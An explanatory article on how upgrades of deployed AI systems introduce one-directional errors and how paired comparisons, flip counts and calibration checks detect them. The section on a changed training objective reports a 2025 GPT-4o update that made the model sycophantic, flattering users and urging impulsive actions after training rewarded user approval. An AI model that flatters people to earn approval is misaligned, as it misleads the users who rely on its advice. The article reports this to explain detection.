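# Detecting and correcting systematic bias after upgrades of deployed AI systems

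## How can a better model introduce a new systematic error?

Organisations often upgrade the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they use. An upgrade, or version change, is any change to a deployed system that can alter its outputs, such as a new release of a hospital's scan-reading software, a refitted credit model at a bank, or a new language model behind a chatbot. Upgrades are usually meant to reduce the number of mistakes, and often they do. They can also change the kind of mistake, so that a system whose errors used to fall on both sides of the truth begins to err mostly on one side. Statisticians call this systematic error, or bias. Detecting it requires comparing the system's outputs with what actually happened.

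### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

An outcome is what turned out to be true of a case, established independently of the system's output. For software that flags possible tumours, the outcome may be a biopsy result. A radiologist's opinion is a weaker substitute, and weaker still if the radiologist saw the software's flag first.

Random error makes some outputs too high and others too low, so over many cases the errors nearly cancel. Systematic error shifts outputs in one direction, so collecting more cases does not reduce it. It can affect all cases or only an identifiable group, such as patients scanned on one make of machine.

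For example, a system might classify 1,000 yes/no cases, of which 300 are really yes. The old version makes 50 false positives (it answers yes when the truth is no) and 50 false negatives (it answers no when the truth is yes). The new version makes 70 false positives and 10 false negatives.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 50 | 70 |
| False negatives | 50 | 10 |
| All errors | 100 | 80 |
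| Accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Predicted positives (actual: 300) | 300 | 360 |
| Excess of predicted over actual positives | 0 points | 6 percentage points |

A new model can make fewer errors overall and still have a larger excess of one kind of error over the other, because accuracy depends only on the total. The total limits the excess, since 80 errors cannot produce an excess of more than 80, but the excess can still grow a lot within that limit.

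The new version's lean toward yes is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 80 errors were equally likely to fall on either side, the difference between the two sides would typically be about nine cases (the square root of 80), but here it is 60. Over 100,000 cases, the new version would give about 6,000 too many yes answers. The old version, if its errors really are balanced, would end up within a hundred or so of the correct total.

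The team that tracks accuracy sees a real improvement. A doctor who uses the system for a few cases a week sees nothing unusual, because its error rate has fallen from 10% to 8%. An auditor who checks only the yes answers finds 81% of them correct, down from 83%, a drop that a small sample would not detect. People who work with totals do notice a change. A clinic that runs a follow-up test after every yes now has 360 tests to do instead of 300, and an official who counts yes answers to estimate how common the disease is will report 36% when the truth is 30%.

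Researchers have studied this problem for years in quantification, the task of estimating how common a category is. Moreo and Sebastiani (2020) point out that standard classifiers minimise the sum of false positives and false negatives, while a correct count requires a small difference between them. Esuli and Sebastiani conclude that one classifier can therefore be both more accurate and more biased than another. Esuli, Fabris and colleagues (2023) write in *Learning to Quantify* that simply counting a classifier's positives usually gives a biased estimate.

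The old version could still have a systematic error even though its false positives and false negatives are equal in number. If all 50 false positives were men and all 50 false negatives were women, the totals would balance but both groups would suffer a systematic error. An imbalance is also not always a fault. A screening programme may well prefer 70 false alarms and 10 missed cancers to an even split, but somebody should have chosen that trade-off and planned for the extra tests.

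### Ranking, calibration and the threshold

Most systems that answer yes or no first compute a score and answer yes when it exceeds a threshold. More generally, a threshold is the score above which an output triggers an action, such as a referral, a fraud check or a blocked message.

Scores can be good in two separate ways. They can rank cases well, so that cases with the event score higher than cases without it. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Scores can also be well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the patients it puts at 10% risk have the event.

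A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If a developer doubles every patient's predicted odds, the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same, but many more patients cross the threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a validation study of 2 million British patients in which two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk had almost equal AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the usual threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2-2011 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham selected 206 because it overestimated risk. Neither model was an upgrade of the other, but a clinic that switched from QRISK2-2011 to NICE Framingham and kept the same threshold would have gained slightly on the AUC and nearly doubled the number of men it selected for treatment.

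Two numbers summarise this kind of miscalibration. They come from the equation

logit(true probability) = a + b × logit(stated probability),

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). An analyst fits a and b by logistic regression of the outcomes on the stated log-odds. The calibration intercept, a, is 0 for a calibrated system and the calibration slope, b, is 1.

An intercept of a = −0.69 with a slope of b = 1 subtracts 0.69 from the log-odds, which halves the odds. A stated risk of 50% (odds of 1) is then really 33%, and a stated 20% is really 11%. A negative intercept with a slope of 1 therefore means that the system overstates risk throughout. An intercept of a = 0 with a slope of b = 0.5 takes the square root of the odds, so a stated 90% (odds of 9) is really 75% (odds of 3), and a stated 10% is really 25%. A slope below 1 means that the stated probabilities are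 too extreme at both ends.

Real systems often show both faults. When researchers in Innsbruck tested a model of coronary artery disease on 4,888 patients, they found a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a calibration slope of 0.63. Van Calster and colleagues interpreted these values to mean that the predicted risks were both too high and too extreme.

Feng's university lecture, *Updating risk prediction models*, describes two ways to estimate the calibration intercept, either with the slope held at 1 or together with the slope. These can give different intercepts for the same data, so a report has to state which it used. The slope alone does not measure calibration, since a system that predicts twice the true odds for everyone still has a perfect slope of 1. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 recent papers explicitly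 interpreted it as a measure of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues warn that even an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 can conceal a calibration curve that bends away from the truth in the middle. Drawing the full curve takes more data, and they cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without.

Calibration also helps to explain an excess of yes answers. If a system is calibrated, its predicted probabilities add up to the right number of positives, a link that *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) sets out formally. Suppose 30% of cases in the 1,000-case example are positive. If the new version's average predicted probability is 36%, its scores are too high. If the average is 30% but 36% of its answers are yes, the scores are right on average, and the threshold is the place to look.

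### Negative and positive flips

Error totals do not show which cases changed, so analysts count flips. This measure goes back to *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a preprint on image classifiers. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse.

A simple identity connects flips to the error rate. Every case is one of four things: right under both versions, wrong under both, a positive flip or a negative flip. The old version's errors are the cases wrong under both plus the positive flips. The new version's errors are the cases wrong under both plus the negative flips. Subtract the first total from the second, and the shared errors drop out:

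change in error rate = negative flips − positive flips, both as shares of all cases.

In the 1,000-case example, the error rate fell by 2 points, so there are 20 more positive flips than negative flips. There are at least 20 negative flips, because the new version has 20 more false positives, and at least 40 positive flips, because it has 40 fewer false negatives. If the two versions share no errors, there are 80 negative flips and 100 positive flips. With yes/no answers, the flips are exactly the cases where the versions disagree, so the disagreement rate is between 6% and 18%. A team can measure this rate before any outcomes are known.

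Many flips do not by themselves amount to a bias. Yan and colleagues trained the same small image network, ResNet-18, twice on the same photographs. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, yet 6.44% of the test images went from right to wrong. By the identity, 6.39% must have gone from wrong to right. These figures do not indicate a bias. To find one, an analyst has to sort the flips by actual outcome. In the 1,000-case example, the actual negatives show 20 more negative than positive flips, and the actual positives show 40 more positive than negative flips. Both differences increase the number of yes answers, and together they make up the excess of 60.

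Published flip rates are easy to misread because papers divide by different totals. Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases that the old version got right. So does *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026), which studies upgrades of the search component that fetches passages for a language model. In one *RAGFlip* comparison, a neural search method replaced a keyword method on 3,452 questions. Successful searches rose from 1,600 to 2,959, with 1,422 questions fixed and 63 broken. Those 63 are 3.9% of the old successes but 1.8% of all questions, and only the second figure fits the identity.

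For an upgrade from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, Yan and colleagues report a negative flip rate of 4.89% of all images. This equals 7.0% of the images that the old network got right. They also report a "relative" rate of 27.12%, which compares the number of flips with the number expected if the two networks erred independently. None of these rates can be compared with other results unless its denominator is known. Multiplying a share of old successes by the old version's accuracy converts it to a share of all cases.

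### What counts as a version change

A new version number is only the most visible sign of a version change. The kinds differ in who makes them and in whether the people who rely on the system hear of them:

- New weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The developer may add data or simply train again. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting values: both scored 78.3%, and they differed on 10.4% of the images.
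- A new architecture, or a new set of categories to choose from.
- New instructions or code around the same model, such as the system prompt (standing text that a language model receives before the user's request) or the software that lets it use tools. Sheng and Lu name both as possible causes of flips, though they tested neither.
- New settings, including thresholds. When Irankhah and Arif changed one parameter of the keyword search from 1.5 to 1.2, 20 of its 1,600 successful searches failed.
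- New serving software. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, note that commercial providers run hidden operations, such as the routing of requests, that can make outputs vary under an unchanged model name.
- New upstream inputs. A laboratory switches to another test kit, or another department recodes a field in the database. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, count such data dependencies among the risks specific to machine learning.

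### The version or the cases?

A bias that appears after an upgrade may not come from the upgrade, because the cases change too. Feng lists shifts in the mix of patients, in clinical practice and in the treatments available. The Innsbruck figures arose without any version change, when researchers applied a model developed at 18 other centres to new patients.

An upgrade and a fall in the share of actual positives can have almost the same effect on accuracy and the excess of predicted positives. The old version wrongly flags 50 of 700 actual negatives and misses 50 of 300 actual positives. If it stays unchanged while the share of actual positives falls from 30% to 5%, it will make about 68 false positives and 8 false negatives in the next 1,000 cases. Accuracy will rise to 92.4% and the excess of predicted positives will rise from 0 to 6 percentage points, nearly matching the new version.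 An analyst who compared only these two measures before and after some date could not tell which cause was responsible.

A change counts as a version change if the same case would have received a different output before it. For example, a hospital makes a version change when it buys a new scanner and the same patient would now get a different score. If the hospital starts to admit different patients, that is a change in the cases. Both can happen at once, and a new version may show its bias only on a type of case that was rare before.

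The cleanest way to answer this question is to compare model versions on the same cases. Yu and colleagues did this with language models that grade search results. They changed only the model version and kept the prompt and documents fixed, so differences in the documents could not explain differences in the grades. Run-to-run noise still could, so they repeated the test three times for one family of commercial models. The share of grades that matched human judgement varied between runs with a standard deviation below 0.1%. This is good evidence that the totals are stable, but weaker evidence that the grades of single documents are, because grades can change in both directions between runs and leave the total unchanged.

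## What new errors have upgrades introduced, and why?

Yu and colleagues' October 2026 study of language models that grade search results used passages from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC (the Text REtrieval Conference, a regular evaluation of search systems). Human assessors had graded each passage from 0, for irrelevant, to 3, and the study treated their grades as the truth. These grades are opinions rather than outcomes in the strict sense, but there is no objective test of relevance.

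The researchers ran 23 model versions from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families with two fixed prompts. With the UMBRELA prompt, the model considers a passage step by step and grades it directly. With the EXAM prompt, the model rates from 0 to 5 how well the passage answers each of a list of questions about the search query, and these ratings determine the grade. The earliest version in each family wrote the questions and later versions reused them, so differences in grades between versions could not be due to changes in the questions.

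Newer versions were not consistently better. The sharpest contrast came when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini. On the 2019 passages, the results were:

| Prompt and measure | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA: exact agreement with human grades | 55.80% | 35.63% |
| UMBRELA: average size of error, in grades | 0.556 | 0.821 |
| UMBRELA: correlation with human grades | 0.609 | 0.557 |
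| EXAM: exact agreement with human grades | 38.95% | 45.06% |
| EXAM: average size of error, in grades | 0.996 | 0.798 |
| EXAM: correlation with human grades | 0.420 | 0.366 |

Whether GPT-5 mini is the better grader depends on the prompt. With the same upgrade, exact agreement fell by 20 percentage points under UMBRELA and rose by 6 under EXAM. On the 2020 passages, it also fell under UMBRELA, from 60.26% to 38.71%, and rose slightly under EXAM, from 50.40% to 51.44%.

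Upgrades that improved grading overall still made some correct grades wrong. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3 under UMBRELA, exact agreement with the human grades rose by 13.0 points on the 2019 passages and 16.9 points on the 2020 passages, but 6.7% of grades were negative flips, meaning they changed from correct to incorrect. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the human grades more often than version 3.1 in both years, but 5.7% of grades were negative flips.

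Yu and colleagues describe these rates as shares of the grades that the old version got right, but their figures only add up if the rates are shares of all grades. In that case, the flip rate for returning to the old version minus the flip rate for the upgrade should equal the upgrade's gain in accuracy. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, those rates are 21.8% and 6.7%, and the difference of 15.1 points lies between the two accuracy gains. The distinction matters most for GPT-5 mini, whose negative flip rate under UMBRELA was 28.0%. GPT-4o mini had matched the human grade on 56% to 60% of passages, so the upgrade lost nearly half of its correct grades, rather than the "over a quarter" in the paper.

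Small updates changed less. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash produced only 2.3% negative flips under UMBRELA. EXAM usually produced more flips than UMBRELA, for example 11.5% against 4.8% between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash. GPT-5 mini was an exception, with 11.5% negative flips under EXAM and 28.0% under UMBRELA. Yu and colleagues suspect that EXAM usually produces more flips because it has many steps, and a small change in one rating can alter the final grade, but they did not test this.

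### A shifted scale and stricter readings

With GPT-5 mini, exact agreement with human grades under UMBRELA collapsed, but the correlation with them fell only a little. A roughly uniform shift in grades could explain this, because such a shift barely changes correlation. If every passage were graded exactly one grade too low, exact agreement would be zero and the correlation would still be perfect.

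This is clearer in the Qwen family. On the 2019 passages, Qwen3-8B matched 42.76% of the human grades under UMBRELA, down from 58.12% for Qwen2.5-7B, while the correlation rose slightly, from 0.535 to 0.547. Wrong grades were off by about the same amount on average, 1.32 grades with the old version and 1.31 with the new one (the average error divided by the share of wrong grades). The new version seems to have ordered the passages about as well as the old one but placed them differently on the scale.

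If an upgrade shifts the score scale and people keep using the old threshold, the resulting errors go in one direction, because all the cases near the threshold move the same way. This has happened with software that scores chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The search grades have not been shown to err in one direction, because the published measures do not separate grades that are too high from grades that are too low, and a scale squeezed toward the middle would produce similar figures. The average signed error would help to settle the question.

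Yu and colleagues looked for causes in one model family, Gemini Flash. For each negative flip on the 2019 passages, they gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the written reasoning of the old and new versions and asked it to name what had gone wrong. There were 4,933 flips under UMBRELA and 6,854 under EXAM across all pairs of versions.

Under UMBRELA, the most common fault (31.3%) was giving too much weight to a single keyword, constraint or side topic. Another 13.9% came from reading the criteria too strictly, for example by giving a very low grade to a highly relevant passage that lacked one minor detail. Under EXAM, a third of the flips involved marginally relevant passages that the new version graded 0. In 18.3%, the final grade contradicted the model's reasoning, and in 14.2% the new version graded a passage too highly when it mentioned the topic only in passing.

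These labels suggest that the new errors lean toward low grades. Under EXAM, excessive strictness accounts for 41.5% of the negative flips and excessive generosity for about 15%. This evidence is limited because one of the versions under study assigned the labels, and the researchers checked only 50 of them by hand. Negative flips also exclude grades that the upgrade corrected. A stricter version will have corrected some grades that used to be too generous, so negative flips alone can't establish the overall lean.

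### A changed training objective

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

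OpenAI refines its chat models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice of signals and their weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

A small change in how reward signals are weighted can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, the frank answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's explanation is similar. It believes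 that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results over these impressions and launched the update, which it later described as the wrong call.

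The A/B test was a weak check for this fault because OpenAI's A/B tests draw partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new training had rewarded the model for earning good ratings. A good result could mean that the answers were better or only more pleasing. To tell which, OpenAI would have needed a measure that did not depend on what users liked, such as whether the advice was sound.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

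In a later and mostly harmless case, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onward mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this pattern to rewards in the training of a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. A feedback loop in training then spread the pattern to other modes.

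Changing a model's training objective tends to produce errors in one direction, because training pushes many answers the same way. These errors can also reach users who never chose the feature that caused them, as happened with the goblins.

### Settings, prompts and serving software

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post-mortem of 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three separate changes:

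| Change | In force, 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (medium instead of high) | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt line that limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen, and in Anthropic's tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users could switch back, but most stayed on the default. The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had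 made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Only users who left a session idle for an hour could encounter the bug. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes was in effect. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce.

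This kind of fault is hard to detect in averages. Suppose a bug affects 5% of sessions and doubles their failure rate from 10% to 20%. The overall failure rate rises only to 10.5%. An analyst who compares all sessions before and after the change needs about 29,000 from each period before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If the analyst knows which kind of session is affected and compares only those, about 100 from each period are enough.

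A prompt line written for one model version can lower the performance of that version and others. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks and found no harm. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, the length limit lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic now plans to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they were written for.

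A prompt can also stay in use after the model version it was written for has been replaced. UMBRELA is based on a prompt that other researchers developed with an early GPT model, which may be one reason it worked much better with GPT-4o mini than with GPT-5 mini.

A correction for an old fault produces a directional error when the fault disappears. If the old version's estimates are 10 points too high, a team may subtract 10 from each one. If the team keeps subtracting 10 after upgrading to an unbiased version, the results will be 10 points too low. Weather services face this risk when they apply corrections fitted to another model to the output of an AI weather model. Other settings can make a system worse without biasing it in one direction. Lower reasoning effort probably causes more mistakes of many kinds, and Anthropic did not report whether the mistakes in Claude Code tended in one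 direction.

Serving software, which runs the model and delivers its answers, can have the same effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs from August and September 2025. One initially sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to misconfigured servers. That share reached 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another bug inserted stray Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

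The third bug began to affect answers after a repair. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a fault that sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug in the software that picks out the most probable words.

Customers may not know when a hosted language model has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) argue that companies that build on these models should therefore run their own checks. A company would write down what its application requires, group its tests by type of risk, and hold back or review any update that fails a group. An overall score could hide a failure in one group. In their example, generated database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured data must always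 have the right format, and there must be no security violations.

Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts by hand, three to five times each, on several Claude models. Database and login code remained stable, but tasks that required a strict data format often broke between versions. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in data that the prompt had not asked for. One function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspect that the provider made an unannounced change, but with so few runs, ordinary variation between answers is just as plausible.

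### Chance differences between training runs

Retraining a model can introduce new errors even when its purpose, data and settings stay the same. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained a simple credit risk model twice on the same 6,000 cases, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. Over 25 repetitions, both models averaged 70.5% accuracy, but the second correctly classified only 94.5% of the cases the first got right. Of the second model's errors, 21.7% were new.

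These two figures are slightly inconsistent, since the first implies that 3.9% of all cases were negative flips and the second implies 6.4%. Both rates are similar to the 6.44% that Yan and colleagues found for image networks, so chance flips are not limited to large neural networks.

Most of the flips in the credit model were in cases near the decision boundary, where a slight change can reverse the answer. Across repeated pairs of models, the flips appeared to come from a pool of about 800 of the 1,973 test cases. Some cases flipped even though one of the models had been confident. These flips are more worrying because users may rely most on confident answers.

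Sheng and Lu tested how far low confidence explains negative flips in real upgrades of language models. They used the AUC to measure how well the old version's low confidence predicted which answers the new version would get wrong. On a multiple-choice test, the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.84 for five upgrades that had raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On programming tasks, it was between 0.44 and 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The programming figures are imprecise because each upgrade produced only 10 to 17 negative flips there, but borderline cases clearly do not account for all negative flips.

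Retraining by itself mostly produces scattered flips in predictions, which nearly cancel in the totals. But the flips are not always independent, because a slightly different decision boundary can move many borderline cases in the same direction. That direction depends on chance during training, but it stays the same for as long as the version is in use.

Adding categories is more likely to produce errors that lean in one direction, because the model can assign cases from the old categories to the new ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes a way to protect the margin, the gap between the right category's score and those of its rivals, when developers add categories to an image classifier. This reduces negative flips in the old categories, but the model may learn the new ones less well.

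### Noisy new data

Developers often upgrade a model by training it on more data, and larger collections tend to contain more wrong labels. Srivastava and colleagues simulated this with software that reads single characters. They trained the first model on a small, clean set and the second on a set five times as large. In the larger set, they swapped some labels between the digit 0 and the letter o, and between the letters i and l. With 25% of these labels wrong, overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy also fell from 79% to 21% on the capital Z, whose labels they had not changed.

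The researchers then considered a finance team that uses this software to read receipts and keeps a list of fake company names such as "G00gle". If errors on separate characters are independent, the old model reads both zeros correctly 79% of the time (0.89 × 0.89) and the new one 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10). The estimated chance of misreading at least one character in the word rises from 85.3% to 99.01%, and for "Nlke" from 55% to 86.4%. The old model was already poor at this task, but nearly all the new errors have the same effect. The misread fake name no longer matches the list, so the receipt goes through.

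Label noise can also harm a group that nobody is monitoring. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and reversed some of the labels on comedy reviews. When they reversed between 40% and 47% of these labels, the new model became more accurate on both positive and negative reviews but less accurate on comedies, so a team that checked only the first two groups would have missed the decline. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips, compared with 20% when the labels were clean.

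Consistently wrong labels, such as zeros that annotators keep labelling as the letter o, produce errors in one direction. If labels in one group are wrong in both directions, errors concentrate in that group but are not necessarily more common in one direction than the other.

Developers can discourage new errors during training by adding a penalty for mistakes on cases that the old version got right. Srivastava and colleagues tried this on an image classifier after swapping some labels between cars and trucks. The penalty reduced these errors and improved overall accuracy, but accuracy on cars and trucks often remained below overall accuracy.

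## How does running both versions on the same cases reveal a new bias?

A team can look for a new bias by running the old and new versions on the same cases and comparing both with the outcomes. Statisticians call this a paired design. It has four steps:

1. Collect cases. They can come from an archive, where the outcomes are already known, or from a parallel run, in which both versions process live cases while only one of them drives decisions.
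2. Run both versions on every case, with the same inputs and with the threshold each would have in use.
3. Sort the cases by outcome. For each outcome, count the cases that changed from no to yes and those that changed from yes to no.
4. Test whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain.

The last step leaves out cases on which the versions agree, because both versions make the same error on them or none. The usual test is the one the statistician McNemar published in 1947. If b cases changed one way and c changed the other, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). When both directions are equally likely, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

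In the earlier 1,000-case example, the new version made fewer errors but gave 60 too many yes answers. If the two versions share no errors, the changes are:

| Actual outcome | No to yes | Yes to no | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (700 cases) | 70 | 50 | 3.3 |
| Yes (300 cases) | 50 | 10 | 26.7 |
| All | 120 | 60 | 20.0 |

A team that tested only accuracy would compare the 100 positive flips, where the new version corrected an error, with the 80 negative flips, where it introduced one. The resulting statistic of 2.2 is well within chance. Counting the same 180 cases by direction makes the lean toward yes obvious. The team still needs the outcomes to tell whether that lean is a new bias, because an upgrade that removes an old bias also produces a large statistic when flips are counted by direction.

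When few cases change, the choice of test matters. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes 8 of 20 tasks and breaks 1. If each of the nine changes were equally likely to be a fix or a break, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.9% of the time. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses this calculation, called the exact test, when fewer than 25 cases change and the chi-square approximation otherwise. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact test too cautious. They recommend a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives 2.1% here.

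### Why pairing needs fewer cases

If each version handles a different sample, one sample may happen to contain harder cases. Running both versions on the same cases removes this source of error. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate the benefit for two versions of a language model that are each right half the time, where 10% of answers flip between right and wrong. The variance of the difference in accuracy falls from 0.5/N with separate samples of N cases to 0.1/N with the same N cases.

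A team would therefore need 1,000 cases with pairing for a 2-point change in accuracy to be twice its standard error. Without pairing, it would need 5,000 cases for each version, or 10,000 in total.

Kübler and colleagues show the effect in a real test of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model they ran with less precise arithmetic to save memory. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. That drop is about four standard errors in the paired comparison, but fewer than two if an analyst treats the two scores as independent.

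Pairing reduces variance less when the versions disagree more. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that pairing typically halves the variance. Kübler and colleagues found a fivefold reduction because they studied altered copies of one model, which probably resemble each other more than successive releases do. An upgrade that changes many answers is therefore harder to check for bias, even with pairing.

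### Two versions of a mammography system

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, applied the paired design to Transpara, commercial software that scores mammograms for signs of breast cancer. They ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 examinations taken in the Norwegian screening programme between 2009 and 2018. Each version scored every examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk.

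Two radiologists had originally read each examination and recalled women with suspicious findings. Screening found 737 cancers this way. Another 200 were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings and within two years of the examination.

| Cancers | Top score, old version | Top score, new version | Rose to top score | Fell from top score | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 | 32.0 |
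| Interval (200) | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 | 0.02 |

Among the cancers found at screening, 69 gained or lost the top score with the new version, and 58 of those gained it. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in ten million trials. The new version gave more top scores overall (10.7% of examinations, up from 10.1%), which could account for some of the gain. But the AUC for these cancers also rose, from 0.949 to 0.976, so the ranking improved as well.

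The upgrade moved 47 of the 200 interval cancers (24%) across the threshold, compared with 9% of the cancers found at screening. Nearly equal numbers moved in each direction, so the net change was close to zero. With only 200 cancers, that estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 6, so a modest improvement is still possible.

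Larsen and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit to what any software can detect in these images. Earlier studies classed only 20–30% of interval cancers as missed at screening. If a tumour left no visible trace, a change in its score would reflect little more than chance.

The new version also gave more top scores to women without cancer. Of the 3,071 examinations that led to false-positive recalls in the original screening, the old version gave 774 the top score and the new version gave 963. The published totals are not enough to calculate McNemar's statistic exactly, but it must be at least 20.6, so chance is a poor explanation. The statistic would equal that minimum if no examination had the top score under both versions, so that 963 rose to the top score and 774 fell from it. This calculation treats the examinations as independent, which is only roughly true because many women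 attended more than once.

### Agreement with radiologists

The share of top scores rose by 6.4 percentage points among cancers that radiologists had found and by 6.2 points among women they had recalled unnecessarily. It fell by half a point among interval cancers, most of which radiologists had missed or could not have seen. It rose by about 0.4 points among all other examinations.

The upgrade therefore mainly raised the scores of examinations that radiologists had also found suspicious, whether or not the woman had cancer. The new version may have learned to imitate radiologists more closely, or it may be better at recognising visible abnormalities, some of which are harmless. These figures fit both explanations, but they provide no evidence that the upgrade helps the software catch what radiologists miss.

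The outcome data also favour software that agrees with radiologists. A woman normally has a biopsy only if radiologists recall her. If the software flags a tumour that they overlooked and that causes no symptoms for two years, the flag counts as a false alarm. The Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* acknowledges this bias and partly corrects for it with an extra analysis that also counts cancers found at the next screening round or later.

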